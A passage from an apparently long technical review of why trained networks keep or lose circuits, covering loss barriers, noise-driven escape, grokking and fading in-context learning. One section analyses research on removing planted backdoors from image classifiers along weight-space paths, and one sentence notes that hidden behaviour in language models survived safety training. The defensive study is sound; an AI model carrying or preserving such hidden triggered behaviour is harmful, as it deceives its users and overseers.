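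Large updates for other features probably overwrote weights that the box circuit happened to use, and no picture gave training a reason to rebuild it. Noise carrying the weights over a ridge would produce a similar result, but this is less likely because the fine-tuning pictures contained no boxes, so nothing on either side of such a ridge would have favored losing the circuit. With only 2,500 pictures, a large learning rate again made networks invariant to the box, but the damage was not specific to that cue, and accuracy on ordinary pictures was often poor. The researchers compare this to training from scratch, which reached 47.5%.

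The weight penalty may also have contributed. It shrinks every weight in proportion to the learning rate, including weights that receive no other gradient. If fine-tuning kept the original batch size, momentum and penalty, 100 passes over 50,000 pictures would shrink such a weight by about 8% at a starting rate of 0.01, and by 58% at 0.1, the starting rate of the original training. Normalization layers can cancel part of this effect. In the experiments with 2,500 pictures, each pass has a twentieth as many steps, so the penalty would hardly matter.

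A weight penalty would therefore slowly shrink a cue circuit that no picture activates, with no loss barrier in the way, as it does the opposed pair of weights in the first section.

### Text classifiers with different shortcuts

The BERT models that Juneja and colleagues compared learned their shortcuts from ordinary data, without training designed to favor a particular cue. Models in one cluster judged whether one sentence follows from another largely by the words the two share. For example, they tended to conclude from "the nurse called the doctor" that the doctor called the nurse. Models in the larger cluster were more sensitive to sentence structure but had their own shortcut of accepting a sentence if it appeared as a grammatical unit inside the other.

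The researchers sorted models into clusters by their convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the straight line between two models. This measure is stricter than the linear barrier and would have detected the rise after the first dip between the aligned Pythia-1B networks. Cluster membership predicted how a model handled misleading word overlap much better than the sharpness of the loss around that model did.

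Juneja and colleagues took the deepening separation between clusters during training as evidence that local minima trap models. But the same pattern could arise if longer training put little pressure on models to switch clusters. This could be the case if few training examples contain the same words in both sentences yet require the answer "no", because relying on word overlap would then add little to the training loss. However, accuracy on ordinary examples differed between the clusters, so relying on overlap may raise the loss somewhat. The researchers measured the barriers on held-out ordinary examples, not on the training loss.

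Blending the weights of two models that both relied on shared words gives some evidence that a loss barrier does not hold the shortcut in place. The blends kept a low loss on ordinary examples, and their loss on sentences designed to defeat the shortcut was significantly lower than that of either original model. At least some of the shortcut's harm could therefore decrease without the model leaving its basin. It is less certain that the models' answers improved, because lower loss did not always bring consistently higher accuracy.

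### Repairing a backdoor along a path

A backdoor is a hidden response that someone has planted in a network. It changes the network's answer only when a particular trigger appears in the input. Clean data contain no trigger, so the backdoor's survival through fine-tuning on them, like the box circuit's survival, would not be evidence of a barrier.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, used a curved path to remove backdoors. They joined two backdoored classifiers with the quadratic curve from Garipov's search and trained the curve's adjustable middle network on a small number of clean images. They then picked a network on the curve, often close to one end. A tenth of the way along, the weights are a mix of 81% the first network, 18% the middle network and 1% the second network.

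The table compares this method with plain fine-tuning on the same clean images. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. "Backdoor" is the share of triggered images that still produced the hidden response.

| Network | Clean images | Path: accuracy | Path: backdoor | Fine-tuning: accuracy | Fine-tuning: backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 88% | 1.1% | 84% | 1.5% |
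| | 250 | 77% | 3.3% | 74% | 1.9% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 87% | 0.6% | 85% | 0.7% |
| | 250 | 77% | 2.3% | 83% | 20% |
| VGG, SVHN | 2,500 | 95% | 2% | 93% | 11% |
| | 250 | 87% | 9% | 89% | 30% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 2,500 | 96% | 2.5% | 96% | 14% |
| | 250 | 89% | 4.3% | 89% | 63% |

The two backdoored VGG networks for CIFAR-10 had accuracies of 85% and 87%, and their backdoors worked at least 98% of the time. The network repaired with 2,500 clean images was at least as accurate as either, and its backdoor was almost gone. Accuracy was lower with fewer images. Zhao and colleagues reported accuracy rather than loss for these paths, but the result suggests that clean performance need not suffer much along a path to a network without the backdoor.

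The path probably loses the backdoor for the same reason that Lubana and colleagues' curves failed on other kinds of images. The search preserves performance on clean images, but nothing in it preserves the response to the trigger. Random changes to the weights would not have been enough to remove the backdoor this way, because they ruined accuracy and mostly left the backdoor working.

Plain fine-tuning also removed much of the backdoor, sometimes nearly all of it, even though keeping the backdoor did not raise the loss on clean images. The updates may have damaged weights that the backdoor used, as with the box circuit at a large learning rate. In other networks the backdoor partly survived. The outcome can therefore depend on how far training disturbs the weights, and neither outcome provides much evidence about barriers.

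When Zhao and colleagues had only one backdoored network, they first fine-tuned it on 2,000 clean images and then drew a path from the original to the fine-tuned copy. The trigger already had no effect on the copy, so the path contributed little to the removal. Against an attacker who had anticipated the path method, the path method gave 90% accuracy and a backdoor rate of 3.8% with 2,500 images, compared with 88% and 4.1% for fine-tuning. The path method's advantage is clearest on SVHN and with few clean images, and much smaller elsewhere.

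The same paper shows that finding a barrier can depend on which loss is used to search for a path. Zhao and colleagues connected ordinary image classifiers to ones they had trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to images. Along a curve found with the ordinary loss, that loss had no barrier, but the loss on altered images rose to a peak. When they searched again using altered images, they could find paths between two networks of the same kind that stayed robust. If a path was not optimized for a particular loss, a peak in that loss is therefore weak evidence that every path has a barrier.

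Researchers have also found hidden behavior in language models that survived safety training. If that training never included the situation that triggers the behavior, the reason may again be that training put no pressure on it.

### Cost, routes and removal for planted circuits

The box circuit and the backdoor lowered the loss on their original training data. On clean fine-tuning data, they added nothing to the loss except possibly a weight penalty, so they were at most slightly costly. They become clearly costly only when the data contain cues that mislead or no longer help, as in the experiment with evenly spread squares.

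Lubana and colleagues found loss barriers on straight lines between networks that use a cue and networks that don't, but they also found curved paths that avoid the barriers. For the backdoored classifiers, accuracy stayed high along these paths given enough clean images. Nobody tested whether a shortcut that raises the loss sits at a local minimum, where the loss increases in every direction. The BERT clusters remain the most plausible candidates, but their barriers are also known only along straight lines.

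Ordinary training removed some circuits more completely than others, depending on the data and on how many weights could change. After fine-tuning at a medium learning rate on CIFAR-10 pictures without boxes, a network still classified images by the box in about four out of five cases where the box and the picture conflicted. A hundred passes over 2,500 clean images cut one backdoor's success rate from nearly 100% to 1.5%, but another's only to 14%. When squares were spread evenly over the classes, fine-tuning all layers removed the inherited sensitivity to them, though Salman and colleagues compared finished networks and did not measure when it disappeared.

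## A network held in a worse state until noise frees it

The classifiers in the previous section kept their shortcuts mainly because training on the new pictures did not penalize them. A better test of protection needs a loss landscape simple enough for researchers to calculate which state is better and how high the barrier is. Ersoy and Wiesner ran such a test in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They put a small network into states they considered worse, and it stayed there for thousands of passes through the data before abruptly leaving. This is the most direct evidence that a barrier can hold training back, though it is less clear how much of the delay the barrier caused.

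### One state for each feature

The network has three layers, 170 weights and no nonlinear function, so it multiplies its input by one matrix. The training data contain two independent correlations between inputs and outputs, called features, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. The rank of the network's matrix is the number of features it has learned. A rank-two network uses both, a rank-one network uses only the stronger, and a rank-zero network always outputs zero.

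A penalty on weight size creates the barriers between these states. To pass a feature on with strength $s$, the network needs a weight in each layer, and the three weights multiply. The cheapest choice is three equal weights $w$ with $w^3=s$. If the feature has strength $c$ in the data and the penalty has strength $\beta$, the feature contributes

$$\tfrac12(s-c)^2+\tfrac32\,\beta\,s^{2/3}$$

to the training loss. As in the earlier example of three weights in a row, learning a new feature raises the loss at first. In a network with two layers, the penalty and the saving in error both grow with $w^2$, and there is no barrier.

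*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) works out these states for linear networks of any depth, without noise. Without the penalty, the lower-rank states are saddles, and training can descend from them.

### Getting into the trap and out again

To trap a network in a worse state, Ersoy and Wiesner first trained it with a penalty of $\beta=0.361$, just above the value at which it loses the second feature, then lowered the penalty to 0.32 and continued training. The network stayed at rank one because that state was still a local minimum. To start from rank zero instead, they first trained at 0.43.

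With a learning rate of 0.08 and batches of 64 examples, the rank-one network learned the second feature after about 5,500 epochs, or passes through the data. The rank-zero network took more than 7,000 epochs to reach rank one and over 10,000 in total to reach rank two. Networks with random starting weights reached rank two in about 10 epochs, so ordinary training did not get stuck at a lower rank by itself.

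### Which state had the lower loss?

Ersoy and Wiesner call rank two the global minimum at $\beta=0.32$. The formula above gives a different answer:

| Feature | Loss without it | Loss at the top of the barrier | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (strength 0.9) | 0.405 | 0.426 | 0.382 |
| Second (strength 0.8) | 0.320 | 0.348 | 0.340 |

The rank-zero network was in a worse state, since learning the first feature lowers the loss by 0.023 after first raising it by 0.021. But learning the second feature raises the loss by 0.020, because the penalty on its weights outweighs the reduction in error. The rank-one network therefore had a lower training loss than the rank-two network, although its predictions were worse. Ersoy and Wiesner identified escapes by prediction error, which leaves out the penalty.

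Their paper also contains a second version of the formula, with a penalty a third as large. That version makes rank two better, but it predicts that the network loses its features at penalties of about 1.05 and 1.23. They measured 0.36 and 0.42, close to the first version's predictions of 0.35 and 0.41. The caption to the plotted runs gives the penalty as 0.03, which adds to the uncertainty. At that value rank two would be much better, but the barrier would be only about 0.00002.

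If the table is right, the second feature's weights are a costly circuit at $\beta=0.32$, and a loss barrier of 0.009 protects them. The barrier blocks every route to their removal, because the second feature's strength must pass through the value at the top of the barrier to reach zero, and the formula gives the lowest possible loss for any given feature strengths.

The circuit becomes costly at a penalty of about 0.295, and its loss barrier disappears at about 0.35. When Ersoy and Wiesner changed the penalty in steps of 0.01 and retrained each time, the second feature's jump came at 0.36. If they were raising the penalty, the network kept the costly circuit until its barrier was gone. They describe the sweep as upward in one place and downward in another, but only an upward sweep fits the theory.

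### How noise and barrier height set the waiting time

To predict how long a trapped network waits, Ersoy and Wiesner used the law from chemistry mentioned in the first section. The average time to cross a barrier of height $\Delta$ at effective temperature $T$ is

$$\tau=\tau_0\,e^{\Delta/T},$$

where $\tau_0$ depends on the shape of the landscape and $T$ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. With a barrier of 0.15 and a temperature of 0.03, the exponential factor is about 150. Halving the temperature to 0.015 raises it to about 22,000. A wait of 10,000 steps would become one of about 1.5 million.

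Training schedules usually lower the learning rate by much more than half. A tenfold cut, which lowers the temperature from 0.03 to 0.003, would raise the factor to about $5\times10^{21}$. The network therefore has almost all of its chance to escape before the decay, and if it is still behind the barrier at that point, it will probably stay there. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* compares this to freezing. Momentum has the opposite effect, and a typical setting of 0.9 raises the effective temperature tenfold.

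Ersoy and Wiesner tested the law on the rank-one trap at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 runs at each. The logarithm of the average escape time rose almost linearly with batch size divided by learning rate ($R^2=0.991$). They inferred an effective barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05 from the slope. This is about fifty times the 0.003 they give for the lowest-loss path, and about five times the 0.028 in the table.

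They attribute the gap to the other 169 directions in which the weights can move. But in the formula they cite, the shape of the landscape in those directions multiplies the waiting time by the same factor at every temperature. That moves the line up or down without changing its slope, so it can't explain a barrier inferred from the slope. The effect would also be in the wrong direction, because they assume that the landscape is broader at the top of the barrier than in the trap, which would make escape faster. An error in their separate estimate of the noise strength could explain some of the gap, because it would change the inferred barrier in proportion.

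The good fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even without a barrier, if each step is a tenth as long, the weights need at least ten times as many steps to move the same distance. If escape times were proportional to 1 over the learning rate, the same five points would still give an $R^2$ of 0.91.

The law also implies that the barrier had little to do with the 5,500-epoch delay at a learning rate of 0.08. The exponent $\Delta/T$ is 160 times as large at 0.0005 as at 0.08. If the slowest runs in the sweep took up to a million epochs on average, the exponent at 0.08 could be no more than about 0.03, and the barrier would have lengthened the wait by at most about 3%. The very gentle slopes near zero strength may have caused most of the delay instead.

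### A rival law based on the logarithm of the loss

The exponential law assumes that noise is equally strong everywhere. In SGD, the noise comes from differences between examples, and these tend to shrink as the network fits the data better. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derived a different law for squared error, in which the noise is proportional to the loss. The waiting time then grows roughly as

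$$\left(\frac{L_{\mathrm{top}}}{L_{\mathrm{min}}}\right)^{B/(\eta h)},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{min}}$ is the loss at the minimum, $L_{\mathrm{top}}$ the loss at the top of the barrier, and $h$ the curvature at the minimum in the direction of escape. The full exponent also contains a term that makes escape faster when the loss curves steeply in many directions.

If the temperature in the exponential law is set to match the noise at the minimum, the two laws agree for low barriers and diverge when the barrier is about as high as the loss at the minimum or higher. With $B/(\eta h)=5$, the factors are:

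| Barrier height relative to the loss at the minimum | Exponential law | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 148 | 32 |
| 10 | about $5\times10^{21}$ | about 160,000 |

The difference therefore matters most for well-trained networks, whose loss is close to zero. Ersoy and Wiesner's measurements can't distinguish between the two laws, because under both, the logarithm of the waiting time rises linearly with $B/\eta$.

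Learning-rate decay still has a strong effect under the power law because the learning rate is in the exponent. In the middle row, halving it raises the factor from 32 to about 1,000. The power law is in the ratio of losses, although *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes the relationship as a power-law dependence on the learning rate.

Mori and colleagues tested their law on linear regression and on a network with ten hidden neurons that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. They timed how long the loss took to rise above a chosen level, which imitates an escape but doesn't involve crossing a barrier. The results matched the theory, though for the network the researchers chose the number of steep directions that gave the best fit.

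### When noise removes features but cannot add them

Minibatch noise may be unable to free a low-rank network. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, studied the same kind of network on matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table. They proved that if the penalty and learning rate are small enough, SGD can jump from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one but never back.

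The three equal weights show why. One step of SGD changes each of them to

$$w-\eta\big[\beta w-(r-w^3)\,w^2\big],$$

where $r$ is the strength of the feature in the current minibatch. The penalty shrinks $w$ in proportion to $w$, while the data increase it only in proportion to $w^2$. If $w$ is below $\beta/r$, the weight shrinks. At $\beta=0.32$, even a minibatch in which the second feature looks twice as strong as it is, with $r=1.6$, shrinks any weight below 0.2. Once $w$ is small enough, no minibatch can increase it.

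On this reasoning, the escapes to higher rank in Ersoy and Wiesner's experiment should not have happened. The theorem doesn't strictly rule them out, because the experiment's penalty and learning rates may be too large for it to apply. But Ersoy and Wiesner's explanation treats SGD as adding random noise of constant strength, which Wang and Jacot argue is misleading for networks like these. It is still unclear what moved the missing features away from zero.

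The theorem makes costly circuits look less secure, since noise can remove a feature even when a barrier surrounds it. In one experiment by Wang and Jacot, noise moved a network toward lower rank rather than lower loss. The network was given three entries of a two-by-two table, with 1 and 1 on the diagonal and 0.25 in one corner. A rank-one matrix fits these if the missing entry is 4. The network began with a rank-two fit and jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps at a high learning rate and penalty. The rank-one fit needs about 30% more squared weight than a rank-two fit with zero in the missing corner, so it has the higher training loss under a small penalty.

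The proof of such jumps relies on SGD drawing examples, by chance, from only part of the table for many steps in a row. Wang and Jacot concede that the average wait for a jump can be "absurdly large". Ordinary training uses every example once per epoch, which may prevent such runs.

### Stochastic collapse

Noise can also pull weights toward a simpler network when there is no barrier to cross. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of weight settings that SGD cannot leave once it reaches them exactly. In the first, a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, and the neuron must output zero for zero input, as ReLU and linear neurons do. In the second, two neurons in the same layer have identical weights and so receive identical updates.

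These settings can attract SGD even when the loss is lower elsewhere. Suppose the loss falls as a weight moves away from zero, so that a small weight grows by 5% per step on average, but minibatch noise makes each step multiply it by either 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chance. One step of each kind multiplies the weight by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so after 100 steps a typical weight has shrunk to about half a percent of its starting size. The average still rises because the weight grows very large in a few runs.

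In the continuous version of this argument, zero attracts the weight if

$$L''(0)+\tfrac12 D''(0)>0,$$

where $L''(0)$ is the curvature of the loss and $D''(0)$ measures how quickly the noise grows away from zero. The noise term is proportional to learning rate over batch size. If it is large enough, SGD can settle at a saddle or even a local maximum of the training loss. Chen and colleagues found vanishing and duplicate neurons in trained deep networks, which suggests that such collapse happens in practice. As with an entropic barrier, lowering the learning rate weakens the attraction and can let training move away, unless the weights are exactly at zero.

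### Trapped without a barrier

Networks trained on one task after another often become worse at learning new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta et al., 2026) traces this problem to weight settings that gradient descent cannot leave. Despite the paper's title, these traps can exist without a rise in loss around them.

A neuron is frozen if its output no longer responds to small changes in its input. For example, a ReLU neuron with a large negative bias may output zero on every example, so its incoming weights receive no gradient. Cloned neurons always give the same output and receive the same error signal. Their weights don't need to be identical, as long as certain sums of them match. The network can still train, but only as a smaller network would.

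Joudaki and colleagues tested this by widening trained networks with clones and training them further. Under both SGD and Adam, the clones in plain layered networks stayed together. Minibatch noise can't separate them, because it pushes them all in the same direction. Adding noise 1% as large as the gradient for a single step was enough to start separating them. Dropout also separated them, because it switches clones off at different times. The ease of escape suggests that these networks were at saddles.

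These traps do more to keep new circuits from forming than to protect old ones. A dead ReLU neuron adds nothing to the output, and cloned neurons that perform a costly computation can still shrink together. The traps could preserve a costly circuit only indirectly, if its replacement needed the dead or cloned neurons to do something new.

### From 170 weights to large networks

Weight penalties in practice are usually far smaller than 0.32, and the barriers in a three-layer linear network shrink roughly with the cube of the penalty. Ersoy and Wiesner ran one experiment with a penalty of 0.0025 and only 25 training examples. The network stayed at rank one for about 1,500 epochs, then learned the second feature, and its error on new data dropped sharply. They present this as a small model of grokking, though a linear network cannot memorize its examples as the networks in the next section do.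 At that penalty the barrier is only about 0.00000001, so the plateau probably occurred because the loss was nearly flat there, not because of the barrier.

Deeper networks have higher barriers. With ten layers and the same small penalty, the barrier against learning the second feature would be about 0.002. But in a transformer each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a new computation may need a chain of only a few weights instead of one in every layer. Ladewig and colleagues report numerical evidence that their results partly carry over to nonlinear networks, but the exact barrier heights apply only to linear ones.

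SGD in large networks may also make occasional very large jumps, as some experiments suggest. If so, the time to escape a basin depends mainly on its width rather than its depth. Researchers dispute this account, and some attribute the extreme gradients in language models to the uneven frequency of words. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) describes landscapes in which escape can be arbitrarily slow at every learning rate, so tuning the learning rate may not always help.

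Joudaki and colleagues' results differ between kinds of network. Slight noise was enough to make clones in the plain networks drift apart, while vision transformers left the trap but stayed close to it.

### Cost, barriers and waiting times

**Does the component raise the training loss?** The rank-zero network had a higher training loss than the rank-one network, but it lacked a useful circuit rather than containing a costly one. At $\beta=0.32$, the second feature's weights do form a costly circuit, according to the version of the formula that matches the measured jumps. They raise the training loss only through the weight penalty, since the feature improves the network's predictions.

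In the linear network, every route to learning a missing feature or removing the costly one has a loss barrier. The barrier to removal is only 0.009 at a penalty of 0.32. The frozen and cloned neurons restrict training without a barrier.

If the penalty sweep went upward, ordinary training removed the second feature only once its barrier had vanished. Ersoy and Wiesner timed escapes from fewer features to more, so their results don't measure how long removal takes. Wang and Jacot's three-layer network lost its extra feature after about 2,000 steps. When they changed the known corner entry from 0.25 to 0.1, none of five three-layer networks lost the feature within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did.

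## Memorizing and in-context circuits that training later abandoned

Ersoy and Wiesner offered their trapped linear networks as a small model of grokking, the late switch from memorizing to generalizing. Other researchers tracked the circuits inside transformers that grok and found that the memorizing circuit forms first. Because this circuit incurs a high weight penalty, training removes it over thousands of steps, even without minibatch noise. In a second group of experiments, training discarded the more general circuit instead.

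### Two ways to add numbers

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition: given two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 112, it must output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Every step used all the training pairs, so the gradient had no minibatch noise. The optimizer, AdamW, also shrank every weight by 0.1% per step, which works much like a penalty on weight size.

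The network soon got every training pair right, but it needed about 10,000 epochs to do well on new pairs. By then it had learned a general method. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and uses trigonometric identities to add the angles. Each possible answer $c$ then gets a score, called a logit, roughly proportional to

$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}.$$

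Every cosine equals 1 for the right answer, but for a wrong answer the cosines at different frequencies take different values and partly cancel. The main network used five frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues could therefore track the general circuit through these five frequencies, while memorization is spread over all frequencies. "Restricted loss" is computed with only the five kept in the output, and it measures how well the general circuit works alone. "Excluded loss" is computed on the training pairs with the five removed, and it measures how well the network does without that circuit.

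| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The rise in excluded loss shows that the network relied less on memorization as the long plateau went on, even though its behavior barely changed. The general circuit had formed well before the network's answers to new pairs improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the lag to the memorizing circuit, which adds noise to the output until cleanup removes that circuit.

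### The same output from smaller weights

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason why training should replace a circuit that already gets every training example right. The usual classification loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, never reaches zero, so larger logits on the right answers always lower it. But larger logits take larger weights, which increase the penalty on weight size. Training therefore favors a more efficient circuit, which produces the same logits with smaller weights.

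In their simplified model, the general circuit adds $G$ to the correct logit and the memorizing circuit adds $M$. On training examples only the sum $G+M$ matters. The squared size of the weights is

$$P_G^2\,G^{2/\kappa}+P_M^2\,M^{2/\kappa},$$

where $P_G$ and $P_M$ are the weight sizes that the circuits need for a logit of 1. The exponent comes from networks with $\kappa$ layers, in which doubling every weight multiplies the output by $2^\kappa$. Varma and colleagues set $P_G=1$, $P_M=2$ and $\kappa=1.2$ in their simulation.

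To produce a logit of 8, the general circuit needs a squared weight size of $8^{5/3}=32$ and the memorizing circuit needs 128. With 113 possible answers, the loss without the penalty is 0.037 for both. If the penalty is 0.0025 times the squared weight size, the total loss is 0.117 for the general circuit and 0.357 for the memorizing one. The memorizing circuit's larger weights therefore give it a higher total loss, although it makes no mistakes on the training data.

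The table shows how the squared weight size changes as output shifts from one circuit to the other, with the sum held at 8. The last column uses $\kappa=3$ for comparison.

| General circuit, $G$ | Memorizing circuit, $M$ | Squared weight size, $\kappa=1.2$ | Squared weight size, $\kappa=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 128 | 16.00 |
| 0.12 | 7.88 | 124.8 | 16.08 |
| 4 | 4 | 50.4 | 12.6 |
| 7.1 | 0.9 | 29.6 | 7.4 |
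| 8 | 0 | 32 | 4.00 |

At $\kappa=1.2$, the penalty falls steadily as the memorizing circuit's share of the output shrinks to one ninth. Removing that last ninth would raise the penalty, so training keeps it.

At $\kappa=3$ the best setting has no memorizing circuit, but the penalty rises slightly before it falls. A network that only memorizes is behind a small barrier like this whenever $\kappa$ is above 2. Here the barrier is about 0.0002 in total loss. Ersoy and Wiesner's barriers have the same source. A transformer could have such barriers too, because its signals pass through more than two weight matrices in a row. But random starting weights already contain weak traces of the general circuit, and Varma and colleagues note that training typically picks the frequencies that were strongest at the start. In the last column, a general circuit that starts above 0.12 is past the top of the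 barrier.

The simulation also shows that a long delay doesn't require a barrier. It used plain gradient descent, without noise, on a loss with no barrier. Each circuit's strength is the product of two factors, and the gradient on each factor is proportional to the other factor. The general circuit's factors started at 0 and 0.005, so the circuit hardly grew for about 2,500 steps before it took over.

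### Changing the size of the dataset

A memorizing circuit has to store each example, so it needs larger weights as the dataset grows, while a general circuit does not. Below some critical dataset size, memorizing should therefore need smaller weights than the general method to produce the same logits. Varma and colleagues tested the claim about weight growth with networks that contained almost only one kind of circuit. Networks trained on random labels, which could only memorize, needed larger weights for the same logits as the dataset grew, and networks that relied on the general method did not.

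The theory also predicts that training can reverse grokking. The researchers trained networks on all the pairs, then only on a small subset, which made the general circuit the costly one. Accuracy on the remaining pairs collapsed, in many runs from 100% to nearly zero. The collapse began at almost the same dataset size regardless of the penalty's strength, as the theory predicts, because a stronger penalty raises the cost of both circuits in the same proportion.

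Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be evenly matched. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six ended with middling accuracy on new pairs. Others stalled at that level and then improved. One run with 1,532 examples stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs before reaching 100%.

### Runs that kept the worse solution

The critical dataset size depended on where training started. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy on new pairs with around 2,000 examples, while networks that started with the general circuit kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues found that the networks that started with the general circuit always converged to a lower training loss, so the others had kept a worse solution.

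In the grokking experiments, the best evidence for protection is that the outcome depended on the starting point, as it would if there were a barrier. Slow training could also cause this dependence. The researchers report that small datasets made it hard to train to convergence, and they guess that many of their partly successful runs would have generalized fully with more time. A random start could also lead to a less efficient version of the general circuit.

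Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized within 40,000 epochs when trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs (1,277 or 2,554 examples). This doesn't by itself show that the memorizing circuit was protected, because Varma and colleagues trained nearly the same transformer on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, and some of their runs generalized after millions of epochs.

In a third case, networks trained on addition modulo 53 kept memorizing under AdamW's usual weight decay but generalized when it was five times as strong. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorizing so few pairs takes little weight, so only a stronger penalty favors the general circuit. On the efficiency account, however, the penalty's strength shouldn't affect which circuit is more efficient. The memorizing circuit would then have been the less efficient one all along, and would have survived the weaker penalty because training removed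 it too slowly or a loss barrier blocked its removal.

Memorization also persisted when the researchers turned off the weight penalty. This is weak evidence about barriers, because the penalty was what put memorization at a disadvantage. Replacing the penalty with moderate dropout also led to grokking.

### Total loss during the takeover

If the training loss, including the weight penalty, falls steadily while one circuit replaces another, there is no barrier along the path training took. Nanda and colleagues plotted the squared weight size separately from the loss without the penalty. During circuit formation, that loss stayed flat while the squared weight size fell smoothly, and during cleanup the weights shrank faster. Varma and colleagues describe another run in which both quantities fell between epochs 200 and 1,500, so any weighted sum of the two must have fallen too.

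AdamW complicates this slightly because it rescales each weight's gradient but applies the shrinkage separately, so it doesn't exactly minimize a fixed sum of loss and penalty. A rise as small as 0.0002 could also be invisible on the plots. The evidence therefore rules out a substantial barrier on the path training took, but not a tiny one. The runs near the critical dataset size are less clear because the training loss kept fluctuating in at least one of them. Varma and colleagues left the explanation to future work.

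### Efficient circuits or a wait for noise

The efficiency account explains why the general circuit ends up with the lower loss, and Ersoy and Wiesner's account explains why reaching a better state takes so long. Both could be partly right, but they conflict over what happens on the plateau. If the network stays there until noise carries it over a barrier, its circuits should fluctuate around a fixed state and then change abruptly. If one circuit is gradually replacing the other, the change should be visible throughout the plateau.

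For modular addition, the measurements fit gradual replacement better than escape over a loss barrier. Excluded loss rose for thousands of epochs before the network's answers to new pairs improved. Also, if minibatches are the only source of noise, full-batch training has an effective temperature of zero, and the escape time under the escape law is infinite. Large optimizer steps can still carry a network over a small barrier, and some networks go through sudden loss spikes called slingshots. But many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks grokked without slingshots.

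Ersoy and Wiesner suggest checking on standard grokking tasks whether the delay follows their escape law and grows with depth, but they did not run these tests. They also expect grokking to proceed in stages, one for each feature. The pauses at intermediate accuracy fit that prediction, but Varma and colleagues think each new stage reflects a more efficient circuit that took longer to learn.

Physicists also disagree about whether an entropic barrier causes grokking. According to Ersoy and Wiesner, Rubin and colleagues proposed that one does, while Zhang and colleagues found no such barrier and compared the delay in generalization to the slow settling of glass.

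The efficiency account is incomplete. Other researchers have seen grokking without a weight penalty, and Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself favors efficient circuits in those cases. They also can't explain why the general circuit forms slowly, or why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks. Nanda and colleagues suggest that each part of a circuit is of little use until the others exist, so the gradients start small and grow together. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents competition between circuits of different efficiency as an explanation of grokking.

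### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that this ability can appear during training and later disappear.

Researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of eight labeled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for it to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. It could also memorize the labels, because they stayed fixed throughout training. To check whether it was copying, the researchers tested it on sequences with new, randomly assigned labels.

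Accuracy on this test rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. Earlier work with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas most of these experiments ran for 50 million. Making the network deeper didn't prevent the decline, but having more kinds of characters slowed it.

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, training replaced copying from context, a general method, with a more specialized one. They describe this as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking. The default training had no weight penalty, and adding one seemed to stop the decline in copying from context. Varma and colleagues think efficiency explains this too, because a general method should need smaller weights when the dataset is large.

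### A replacement built from the old circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied the internals of a two-layer transformer trained on a similar task, with two labeled pictures before the one to identify. They found that its final strategy is a hybrid. The network memorizes each character's label but outputs that label only if it appears in the input.

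The researchers swapped the two labels in the input to see which strategy dominated. A network that copies gives the swapped label, while one that uses the hybrid strategy gives the label it learned in training. Both strategies coexisted between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the network gradually shifted from copying to the hybrid.

Copying requires two layers to work together. Attention heads in the first layer attach information about each picture to the label that follows it, and heads in the second layer then find the label whose picture matches the last one. During the takeover, the first-layer heads switched from attending to the preceding picture to attending to their own position, while the second layer hardly changed. When the researchers put the final second layer into networks from earlier in training, those networks behaved almost as before. Freezing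 the first layer partway through stopped the shift between strategies.

The exchange on grokking described earlier left open whether a new circuit that had to reuse an old circuit's weights could replace it without a large barrier. Here the hybrid strategy reused half of the copying circuit and still took over gradually.

The shared layer also helped copying form. A new network trained on data that only copying could solve got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it a second layer from a network that had already switched to the hybrid strategy. Once a network had fully learned the hybrid strategy, however, copying did not emerge even on data that allowed it.

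Singh and colleagues built a small mathematical model of this mix of competition and cooperation. With one number for each part instead of a vector, its loss is

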